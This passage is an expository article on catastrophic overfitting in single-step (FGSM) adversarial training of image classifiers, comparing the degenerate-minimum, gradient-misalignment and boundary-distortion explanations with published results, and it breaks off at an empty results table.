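# Why single-step adversarial training suddenly loses robustness: the competing explanations

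## What single-step adversarial training is and how it fails

Single-step adversarial training trains an image classifier to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. It alters each training image with a single step along the gradient of the network's loss, then updates the network on the altered copy. This takes about twice the computation of ordinary training, whereas the usual multi-step method can take ten times as much. But partway through a run, often within one epoch (one pass over the training set), the network can lose all its robustness to multi-step attacks while its accuracy on the single-step attack stays high or rises. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. They have proposed several explanations since 2020 but have not settled on one.

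### Adversarial examples and the training objective

Even a linear classifier has adversarial examples, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this case to explain why they are so common. A linear classifier scores an image by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the products. Suppose an attacker moves every pixel by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If the image has n pixel values and the weights have average absolute value m, the score changes by εmn. This change grows with the number of pixels, so in a large image, changes too small to see can add up to enough to alter the classification. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

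The perturbation budget ε is the most an attack may change any pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, so each colour value can move by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast training against such an attacker as a min-max problem:

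$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here x is an image with label y from the data distribution D, θ denotes the network's weights, δ is the perturbation, and ℓ is the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The condition on δ keeps the change to every pixel within the budget. The inner maximization searches for the perturbation of each image that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the loss low on the perturbed images. If the true maximum loss for an image is close to zero, no perturbation within the budget can make the network misclassify it.

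Finding the true maximum is NP-hard, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, and a training run would have to find it again for every image each time the weights change. Practical methods therefore approximate it, and they differ mainly in how many gradient steps they use.

### One gradient step or many

The cheapest approximation replaces the loss with a linear function. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, taken at the unmodified image. To first order,

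$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Each pixel contributes its own term to the sum, so an attacker can maximize the terms separately. The term for pixel i is largest when δ_i has the same sign as g_i and the full permitted size. The exact solution of the linearized problem is therefore

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y;\theta)\big).$$

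This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It finds the worst perturbation for logistic regression, but it is guaranteed to do so for a deep network only if the gradient is constant everywhere within the budget around the image, a property known as local linearity.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does not rely on a single linear approximation. It takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each new point:

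$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x+\delta^{t},y;\theta)\big)\Big)$$

The operator Π clips any pixel change that exceeds the budget back to the budget's limit. PGD updates its direction at each step, so it can follow a curved loss surface. PGD-10 takes ten such steps. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case that any gradient-based attack would find.

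Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training, which computes one gradient per image, with respect to the weights. FGSM training adds a second gradient, with respect to the pixels, and N-step PGD training adds N. In *Fast is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that an epoch on one graphics card took about 25 seconds with a single-step attack and 105 seconds with seven-step PGD, close to the ratio of two gradients to eight.

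Wong and colleagues trained with a variant of FGSM that starts from a random point. The attack, FGSM-RS for short, draws a perturbation η uniformly from the budget, computes the gradient there, takes one step and clips the result:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM-RS}} = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d}\Big(\eta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big)\Big)$$

In "Fast Is Better than Free" (Wong et al.), single-step training with a random start and a step size of 1.25ε produced a CIFAR-10 classifier with 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes. The random start made single-step training look like a full substitute for PGD training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later traced the benefit of the random start to smaller perturbations on average.

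### The collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical failure when they trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network of moderate size, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. For more than 20 epochs, the average loss under PGD never exceeded the average loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so the approximation held up well. Then, around epoch 23, the network's accuracy on PGD-attacked test images fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Its accuracy on FGSM-attacked images rose at the same time from 43.5% to 86.7%, so testing with FGSM alone would have made the network appear twice as robust.

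The table gives Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results at the end of training. They attacked the models with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts, and the rows for adversarially trained models are averages over five runs.

| Training method | Training ε | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 94.03% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 85.16% | 0.02% |
| FGSM-RS | 8/255 | 84.32% | 45.10% |
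| PGD-10 | 8/255 | 81.88% | 50.04% |
| FGSM | 16/255 | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 16/255 | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| PGD-10 | 16/255 | 60.28% | 33.24% |

A general definition of catastrophic overfitting has to compare accuracy on two attacks. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define it as a sudden rise in accuracy on the training attack together with a sudden fall in accuracy on a stronger attack, on both training and test images. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, turns this into a rule for checking training logs. PGD-10 accuracy on validation images must drop by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch and stay below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%. The three-epoch condition excludes brief dips, and the FGSM condition excludes runs in which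 training has failed altogether. The thresholds suit CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At 16/255, even PGD-10 training reaches only about 33% robust accuracy, so a network's accuracy may never be high enough to fall by more than 30 points.

The failure can also occur when training uses multi-step attacks, though *SORA* (2026) describes it as more prevalent in single-step training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it with two-step PGD at 16/255, where the final PGD accuracy averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs.

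### The degenerate minimum

Researchers found networks in the collapsed state years before they observed a collapse during training. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM images and cut one network's error on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also tested with FGSM, so the result could not show whether the network was vulnerable to stronger attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended single-step training to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and obtained robustness to single-step attacks. A year later, Mądry and colleagues reported that networks trained with FGSM at a large ε had no robustness to PGD.

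Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed how the training objective permits this. Once FGSM stands in for the inner maximization, the network's weights affect both sides of the problem: they determine how the network classifies an attacked image, and they also determine the gradient from which the attack is computed. A sufficiently flexible network can then reach a minimal training loss in two very different ways. It can become robust, so that the loss is low everywhere within the budget:

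$$\ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta) \approx 0$$

Or it can bend its loss surface near the training images until the gradient no longer points towards damaging perturbations:

$$\ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)$$

Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate minimum. The training loss is low because the attack has become weak, even though damaging perturbations still exist within the budget.

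They found signs of it in the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. A single-step attack computed on that network caused it to misclassify 26.6% of test images, while the same attack computed on a different, undefended network caused it to misclassify 36.3%. An ordinary network, by contrast, is far more vulnerable to attacks computed from its own gradients than to those computed from another network's. The perturbations computed on the defended network were also less effective against an undefended network, causing a 31.1% error rate, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on the defended network's ordinary counterpart. If the defended network had merely become familiar with its own attack, the perturbations computed on it would still have fooled other networks.

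The argument shows that a degenerate solution exists, and the measurements show that some trained networks resemble it. Neither explains why or when training would move from a robust solution to the degenerate one. That question became pressing in 2020, when Wong and colleagues plotted robustness during training, saw it vanish within a couple of epochs and named the phenomenon. They also found that stopping early was a crude remedy. The collapse also appears on the training images, so testing one training batch with five-step PGD after each epoch is enough to detect it. Stopping at that point left a plain FGSM network with 38.86% PGD accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended early.

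### Robust overfitting is a different failure

Adversarial training has another well-known problem with a similar name, robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) gave it that name in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, where they trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD for 200 epochs. The error on PGD-attacked test images fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then rose gradually to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

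Robust overfitting resembles ordinary overfitting in that the network does better on its training images and worse on new ones under the same attack. In catastrophic overfitting, the gap is between the network's performance against two different attacks, and it appears even on the training images. The two can occur separately. When Rice and colleagues shortened the step of their single-step attack to 7/255, they avoided catastrophic overfitting, but the robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8% over a long run.

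The sudden and gradual losses of robustness may still have a common cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also distinguishes the two, but argues that in both cases the network forgets features that several classes share. Its evidence for the sudden loss is that a measure of this sharing drops sharply once robustness has gone. That timing fits forgetting as either a cause or a consequence of the collapse.

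### What an explanation has to account for

Robustness collapses suddenly rather than eroding steadily. Pan repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saw PGD-10 accuracy fall from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the drop took about 75 batches. In another series of checkpoints, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the same 100 batches in which PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%.

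The collapse also depends on the perturbation budget used in training. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM worked up to 6/255 and FGSM-RS up to 9/255, with no robustness left at 10/255. *Make Some Noise* (2022) reports that, when tested at 8/255, FGSM-RS networks trained at 8/255 reached 46.08% PGD accuracy and those trained at 12/255 reached zero. There is no universal threshold, however. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM-RS collapse after about three epochs while plain FGSM survived, the opposite of the order on CIFAR-10, though they did not repeat the experiment over several random seeds.

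Accuracy on FGSM-attacked images can exceed accuracy on clean ones, which means the attack is helping the network rather than merely failing to harm it. Kurakin and colleagues observed this effect and called it label leaking because the attack uses the true label. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) reports the same reversal in the loss. In a small network learning handwritten digits, the ratio of the loss on attacked images to the loss on clean ones first rose, then fell quickly, and dropped below one after about 2,000 training iterations.

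The clean accuracy of collapsed networks is also puzzling. If FGSM perturbations no longer reduce accuracy, training should resemble ordinary training, which reaches 94.03% on clean CIFAR-10 images. But networks trained with plain FGSM ended at 85.16% with a budget of 8/255 and at 73.76% with 16/255. Networks trained with PGD-10 at 16/255 had even lower clean accuracy, but they gained robustness, which the collapsed FGSM networks did not.

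Finally, single-step training works at first. The degenerate minimum is available to the network from the start, but the run that collapsed around epoch 23 first reached 40.1% accuracy on PGD-attacked images. The attack formula and budget did not change, so an explanation has to cover what changes in the network's weights around that epoch and why a single gradient step was good enough until then.

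## The gradient misalignment explanation

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that single-step training works as long as the loss stays close to linear around each image, because the FGSM perturbation is then nearly as damaging as any PGD could find. In their account, when the loss stops being locally linear, the gradient at the image no longer points towards the damaging perturbations, so the network trains on weak attacks and loses its robustness to strong ones.

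An inequality in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) makes the dependence on linearity precise. Let γ be the largest error that the linear approximation of the loss makes anywhere within the budget around an image x. Then every permitted perturbation δ satisfies

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)| \;\le\; |\delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)| + \gamma .$$

FGSM maximizes only the first term on the right. The true maximum loss is at most γ above the linear approximation's prediction for FGSM, and the loss FGSM reaches is at most γ below that prediction, so FGSM comes within 2γ of the worst case. Training on FGSM images therefore nearly solves the min-max problem when γ is small, but when γ is large the bound is too loose to guarantee this.

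The error of the linear approximation also depends on the size of the perturbation. In a Taylor expansion, the first omitted term grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so doubling ε roughly quadruples the error if the curvature stays the same. The expansion does not strictly apply to these networks, because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so put kinks in the loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured the error directly on 512 test images. They took perturbations that moved every pixel by 8/255 and restored varying fractions of the pixels to their original values. Longer perturbations gave larger errors even though the largest change to any pixel stayed the same. This fits the finding that training with a larger ε is more likely to end in collapse.

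Others had already noticed that FGSM weakens as training goes on. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and compared its average loss under FGSM and PGD attacks. After 4,000 iterations, the two attacks raised the loss by similar amounts. After 60,000 iterations, PGD raised it far more, and plots of the loss showed sharp curvature close to the images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a single number for local linearity that they could track through a run and then try to control.

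### Two different cosines

That number is the gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy of it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\;\eta\sim\mathcal{U}([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d)}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y;\theta),\,\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

The random perturbation η changes each pixel value independently by an amount between −ε and ε. Alignment equals 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and is close to 0 if the gradients at nearby points are almost at right angles.

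Low alignment is a sign of curvature. Write g for the gradient at x and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. For a small η the gradient at x + η is approximately g + Hη. The part of Hη that is perpendicular to g turns the gradient, and the part parallel to g only changes its length, so

$$1-\cos \;\approx\; \frac{\|(H\eta)_{\perp g}\|^2}{2\,\|g\|^2}.$$

*SORA* derives this approximation for a closely related cosine, between the gradients at the start and end points of a single-step attack. The formula shows that alignment depends on the gradient's size as well as on curvature, since the same curvature turns a small gradient further than a large one.

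Gradient alignment, which compares two gradients and involves no attack, is different from the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations of the same image. The two values can differ because FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient. In a two-pixel image, for example, the gradients (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) have a cosine of about 0.2 but give the same sign step. The gradients (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but their sign steps are at right angles.

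Gradient alignment and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations moved together in all of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, but they differ as explanations. A low cosine between the perturbations nearly restates that FGSM has stopped finding what PGD finds. Gradient alignment describes the loss surface itself, so a fall in alignment could be a reason FGSM fails.

### The measurements

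In the ResNet-18 run that collapsed around epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations also dropped sharply, at the same time as PGD accuracy fell to zero. With PGD-10 training, alignment declined only gradually.

Pan measured the second cosine over a shorter interval and saw it fall from 0.82 to 0.00 within 100 batches. He also kept a running average of the network's weights and tested the averaged network at the same checkpoints. Its cosine stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, and its PGD-10 accuracy stayed between 44% and 46%. The current and averaged weights therefore differed in both robustness and alignment at the same point in the run.

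Tramèr and colleagues had compared single-step and multi-step perturbations on ImageNet three years before Andriushchenko and Flammarion. The average cosine between the two was 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for one trained on single-step attacks. Even the ordinary network's value is far below the 0.82 that Pan measured before the collapse, so a cosine from one combination of network, data and attack is a poor guide to another. The defended network's gradients were misleading, but they were also larger than the ordinary network's, with an average length of 0.17 compared with 0.10. This is the reverse of what Tramèr and colleagues would have found if the loss had simply become flat near the images, leaving a gradient attack with little to follow.

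These measurements show that linearity and robustness disappear within the same epoch, though *SORA* reports that alignment begins to fall slightly before FGSM and PGD accuracy separate. They do not show what inside the network destroys the linearity. A ResNet-18 has millions of weights, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied a network small enough to inspect.

### One filter in a network of four

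The small network has a single convolutional layer with four 3 × 3 filters, followed by ReLU units and a final layer that produces class scores. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained it on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 10/255. It collapsed around epoch 6 in the same way as the ResNet, so the collapse does not require depth or a surplus of parameters. PGD accuracy and both cosines fell, and the loss under PGD grew about tenfold while the loss under FGSM decreased.

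One of the four filters had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector from image processing. A simple Laplace filter multiplies the centre pixel by four and subtracts the four pixels next to it. In smooth regions the result is zero at any brightness, but if noise raises the centre by ε and lowers each of the four neighbours by ε, the result is 8ε. Such a filter therefore outputs almost only amplified noise in these regions. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added random noise within the budget to the images, this filter's output changed drastically and the other three filters' outputs only slightly.

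The filter kept its direction until the end of training, but it grew in magnitude, as did the weights that carry its output to the final layer. It therefore came to dominate the network's predictions and gradients. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion then set the filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, back to its level before the collapse.

This is stronger evidence than two curves that fall together, because it traces nearly all the lost linearity to one component. But the published recovery is in gradient alignment, which measures linearity, not in PGD accuracy, so it is still unclear whether the other three filters would have made a robust classifier by themselves.

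To show how a noise-sensitive filter lowers alignment, Andriushchenko and Flammarion worked out the cosine for a network with only one filter w, applied to k separate patches of the image. Call a patch active if the filter's output plus a bias is at least zero. The ReLU blocks the gradient on inactive patches. On an active patch i, the gradient is the filter w multiplied by an outgoing weight u_i and by a factor common to all patches. Let a_i be 1 if patch i is active in the original image and 0 otherwise, and let a′_i be the same for the noisy copy. The filter and the common factor cancel, which leaves

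$$\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big)=\frac{\sum_i u_i^2\,a_i\,a'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2\,a_i\;\cdot\;\sum_i u_i^2\,a'_i}} .$$

If all the outgoing weights are equal, the formula only requires counting active patches. Suppose an ordinary filter is active on 40 patches of the original image and 42 of the noisy copy, with 38 in common. The cosine is 38/√(40·42), or about 0.93. If a Laplace-like filter is active on 2 patches of the original and 50 of the noisy copy, with 1 in common, the cosine is 1/√(2·50) = 0.1.

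The second case resembles what happened in the four-filter network. On clean images, the Laplace-like filter's output plus its bias was mostly negative, so few positions were active, but random noise activated nearly half of the positions. In this case, FGSM fails on the single-filter model because the gradient at the original image is exactly zero on the inactive patches. FGSM therefore leaves their pixels unchanged, even though a small change would activate many of these patches and alter the prediction. PGD from a random starting point begins with some of them active, so its gradients include them.

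### Why single-step training works at first

If single-step training can end in such a state, it remains to explain why it produces real robustness beforehand. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's answer is that a newly initialized network is already close to locally linear. They proved a version of this for a network with one convolutional layer, random Gaussian weights, zero biases and image patches z drawn uniformly at random. Let r be a filter's weighted sum over a patch, divided by the length of the filter's weight vector, and let A be the gradient alignment. As the number of patches k and the number of filters m grow without limit,

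$$\lim_{k,m\to\infty} A \;\ge\; \max\Big\{0.5,\;\; 1-\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-r^2/\varepsilon^2)\big]}\Big\},$$

where the expectation averages over random filters and patches.

The lower limit of 0.5 follows from symmetry. The outgoing weights are independent and have mean zero, so terms that mix two different filters cancel. Alignment then reduces to the share of active filter and patch pairs that stay active under noise, with filters with larger norms counting for more. An active pair has a positive output, so noise deactivates it only by contributing a negative amount larger in magnitude than that output. Since the noise's contribution is equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens at most half the time.

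The other expression in the lemma is tighter for realistic budgets. If a filter's output is large compared with ε, independent changes to the pixels mostly cancel in the weighted sum and rarely push it below zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion estimated numerically that the bound is at least 0.7 for budgets up to 0.1, about three times 8/255. After the collapse, alignment in the trained four-filter network was only about 0.1.

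The lemma covers only a wide, single-layer network, but ResNet-18 behaved similarly, with an alignment of 0.85 at initialization. A single gradient step is therefore a good attack on a newly initialized network, so FGSM training starts out as a close approximation to PGD training and makes the network robust for the same reason. The degenerate minimum exists from the beginning, but random weights lie far from it. The lemma cannot predict how long FGSM remains a good attack, because its proof needs independent weights and training makes them dependent from the first update.

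### Forcing the gradients to stay aligned

If misalignment causes the collapse, keeping the gradients aligned should prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with a regularizer, GradAlign, which adds a penalty for misalignment to the training loss:

$$\Omega(x,y,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{U}([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d)}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y;\theta),\,\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

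Training minimizes the loss on FGSM images plus λΩ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty Ω. The penalty depends on the directions of the gradients, not their lengths. Training was about three times slower than plain FGSM training because Ω already contains gradients with respect to the pixels, and the optimizer has to differentiate those again with respect to the weights.

The table compares PGD accuracy with and without the penalty for networks tested at the budget used in training. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

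| Dataset | ε | FGSM | FGSM + GradAlign | PGD-2 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.02% | 47.58% | 48.43% | 50.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 0.00% | 28.88% | 9.92% | 33.24% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 0.04% | 42.08% | 47.28% | 52.08% |
| SVHN | 12/255 | 0.00% | 24.04% | 14.30% | 38.32% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse in every setting in the table, and also on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 and 32/255, where the networks reached 17.07% and 12.93% PGD accuracy. The second figure is barely above the 10% a classifier would get by always choosing the same class, so it shows only that there was no sudden failure. At 8/255, the collapse did not occur even when training lasted 200 epochs.

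The effect of the penalty's strength, λ, fits the explanation. At 16/255, some runs with a small λ collapsed and others did not, while any λ between 0.25 and 4 gave at least 26% PGD accuracy. GradAlign also stabilized two-step PGD training at 16/255, raising average PGD accuracy to 29.80% and cutting the standard deviation between runs to 0.42 points.

PGD, like FGSM, relies on a network's gradients, so misleading gradients can make a network appear robust when it isn't. To check for this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the test with AutoAttack, a suite of four strong attacks. Accuracy at 8/255 fell by about three points to 44.54%, compared with a drop of a little over two points for an FGSM-RS network that had not collapsed. At 16/255 accuracy fell further, from 28.88% to 20.56%, but the network was still partly robust, whereas plain FGSM training had left no robustness.

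Multi-step PGD is a strong practical alternative to GradAlign. A reviewer of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's paper objected that a method three times slower than FGSM training should be compared with three-step PGD. Even two-step PGD does better than GradAlign at 8/255 on both datasets. GradAlign does better only at larger perturbation budgets, where two-step PGD begins to collapse.

About the cause, the experiment shows only that aligned gradients are enough to keep FGSM training from collapsing. Aligned gradients alone do not make a network robust. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion applied the penalty without FGSM images, robustness hardly improved. This agrees with the inequality from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, since a perfectly linear loss can still rise steeply within the budget. The robustness comes from training on the single-step attack, which linearity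 makes accurate.

Other gradient penalties also help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined FGSM training with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, and separately with CURE, an existing regularizer that penalizes the difference between the gradients at the image and at its FGSM copy. Both prevented the collapse at 8/255. At 16/255, CURE still worked, with 25.38% PGD accuracy, but the length penalty gave an unstable 13.64%. The penalties that compare gradients at two points worked better at the larger budget, as one would expect if linearity is what matters. But the length penalty's success at 8/255 shows that other constraints can also prevent the collapse.

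A more basic limitation applies to all of them. GradAlign penalizes low gradient alignment, and collapsed networks have low alignment, so a strong enough penalty would keep a network out of that state regardless of what causes the collapse.

### Results that do not fit

The ImageNet experiments only partly followed the pattern. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-50, a deeper network, and saw no collapse with plain FGSM at 2/255 or 4/255. Alignment declined slowly in those runs, much as it did with PGD training on CIFAR-10. At 6/255, only FGSM-RS collapsed. The network trained with it lost alignment and robustness together and ended with 0.1% PGD accuracy. Plain FGSM reached 20.6%, and about the same with GradAlign added (20.3%).

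Alignment and robustness were linked in all these runs, but the prediction of which network would lose its alignment was wrong. Random starts shorten the average perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate, so FGSM-RS should have been the safer method. With one run per setting, the reversal could be chance. It could also mean that factors other than perturbation length affect when the linear approximation fails.

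Sivashankar and Selvam (2021) challenge this explanation more directly in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*. They trained a small five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 16/255 and tracked alignment and accuracy under PGD-10. Robustness kept rising after alignment had dropped considerably. It later declined, then recovered even though alignment was almost zero by then. When they added GradAlign, alignment stayed high and robustness did not decline. They concluded that local linearity is probably sufficient to prevent the collapse but not necessary.

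The experiment separates gradient alignment from robustness, which had always fallen together in ResNet-18, but it is weak evidence about larger networks. The decline and recovery took about 40 epochs, whereas a sudden collapse happens within one, and the small network was less accurate than a ResNet. Sivashankar and Selvam also measured robustness only with PGD-10 on 1,000 images. On a loss surface with almost no alignment, ten gradient steps may miss damaging perturbations, so some of the measured robustness could be an artefact of the attack.

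### What makes the network lose linearity

The main objection is that the explanation describes how FGSM fails once the loss is no longer locally linear, but not why training makes the loss non-linear. The four-filter network attributes the non-linearity to a noise-sensitive filter, but a reviewer of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's paper asked why FGSM training would produce such a filter, and neither the single-filter formula nor the lemma answers that. The filter may also be peculiar to small networks, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks and could not identify any.

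They suggest a connection with an earlier finding about ordinary training: stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for updating a network's weights, learns simple functions first and more complex ones later. Loss of local linearity would then be one form of growing complexity. This may well be part of the answer, since alignment also declines under PGD training. But that decline is gradual, even though PGD training uses the same kind of weight updates, so growing complexity alone does not explain a fall from 0.95 to 0.05 in one epoch. The choice of attack must matter too. As Tramèr and colleagues argued, a network can lower its loss under FGSM training by making the attack fail. This is much harder under PGD training. The difference gives a reason why the network would become less linear under FGSM training, but it does not explain what triggers the change after 20 epochs of stable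 training.

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, accept that collapsed networks are highly non-linear but object that nobody had identified the cause, which they look for in the training data. Pan objects instead that gradient alignment and the other remedies act on the attack or the loss, and do not explain why an optimizer that kept the network robust one epoch earlier cannot make it robust again.

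## The boundary distortion explanation

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) attributes the loss of robustness to the attack's fixed length, whereas the gradient misalignment explanation concerns its direction. FGSM moves every image by the full perturbation budget, so the network trains only on the far end of the line that runs from the image along the attack direction. It can therefore learn to classify that endpoint correctly while misclassifying points closer to the image. Kim and colleagues call this decision boundary distortion, and they call the misclassified stretch of the line a distorted interval.

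FGSM jumps over such an interval, but PGD's smaller steps can land inside it. A smaller perturbation is then the stronger attack, contrary to the usual assumption.

### A quadratic example

Suppose an attacker can change a single pixel value by an amount δ, and the loss changes by

$$g\delta-\tfrac12 h\delta^2 ,$$

where g is the slope of the loss at the image and h is the strength of its downward curvature. Let g = 1 and ε = 0.1. FGSM moves to δ = 0.1. But the slope at δ is g − hδ, so the loss peaks at δ = g/h if that point lies within the budget.

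| Curvature h | Best δ | Loss change at the best δ | Loss change at the full step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 15 | 0.067 | +0.033 | +0.025 |
| 20 | 0.05 | +0.025 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.025 | +0.0125 | −0.1 |

Up to h = 10, the full step is the best attack. Between 10 and 20, it overshoots the peak but still raises the loss. Above 20, which is 2g/ε, the full step lowers the loss, so training on it is no longer adversarial. Doubling ε halves both thresholds, so with a larger budget the full step fails at lower curvature.

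The slope must increase along with the curvature to create a damaging perturbation, because the highest loss in the table falls as h grows. With g = 6 and h = 240, the loss still peaks at 0.025, where it has risen by 0.075, while the full step lowers it by 0.6. Kim and colleagues measured a steepening of this size during a collapse, when the squared length of the loss gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier value, making the gradient about six times longer.

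*SORA* derives the same result for whole images. Let g now be the gradient vector, p the vector of its signs and H the Hessian. If the loss is quadratic and curves downwards along p, the best step size in that direction is

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\|g\|_1}{-\,p^{\top}Hp},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With one pixel, this is g/h. If the loss does not curve downwards along p, it has no peak there and the full budget is best.

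### Measuring the interval

Kim and colleagues looked for distorted intervals in a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, while training it on CIFAR-10 with FGSM-RS at 8/255 for 200 epochs. For each image that the network classified correctly both without a perturbation and at the full step, they tested 100 points along the attack direction. They defined distortion as the share of these images with at least one misclassified point before the endpoint.

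Distortion appeared in epoch 22, when accuracy under seven-step PGD fell sharply. It disappeared around epoch 45, and robustness recovered immediately. After epoch 72, distortion returned and the network permanently lost its robustness. Networks trained with two-step PGD or with TRADES, another multi-step method, never showed distortion.

The two curves are partly bound to move together, because an image with a misclassified point inside the budget is by definition not robust. The measurement is still informative, because damaging perturbations could have been anywhere in the budget and many of them lay on the FGSM line itself. *SORA* reports a similar pattern for a collapsed network trained at 8/255, whose accuracy dropped sharply under FGSM with a step of 2/255 but was high at 6/255.

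PGD perturbations also became smaller during the collapse, which Kim and colleagues read as further evidence that small perturbations suffice. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) found the same shrinkage with the Frank-Wolfe attack, which averages several sign steps instead of adding them up. In an FGSM run at 8/255, the attack's perturbations were large at peak robustness in epoch 15 and began shifting towards small values around epoch 23. But the perturbations from a two-step version shrank too, although they fooled the network only 16% of the time. An average of sign steps is short when the steps point in different directions, so short perturbations are evidence of curvature, but not necessarily of a misclassified interval.

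### Choosing a step for each image

If the fixed length is to blame, a variable length should prevent the collapse. Kim and colleagues keep the single-step direction δ but choose how far to go along it separately for each image. They divide δ into c equal parts, run the network at each division and train on the nearest point that it misclassifies:

$$k^*=\min\{k\in[0,1] : f(x+k\delta)\neq y\},$$

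where f(x) is the predicted class. If the network classifies every point correctly, they use the full step. If it already gets the starting image wrong, they add no perturbation. Early in training this is the case for almost every image, so the average perturbation starts near zero and grows. The extra points need only forward passes through the network, which cost less than gradients.

The table gives Kim and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 200 epochs, averaged over three random seeds. The PGD attack took 50 steps.

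| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
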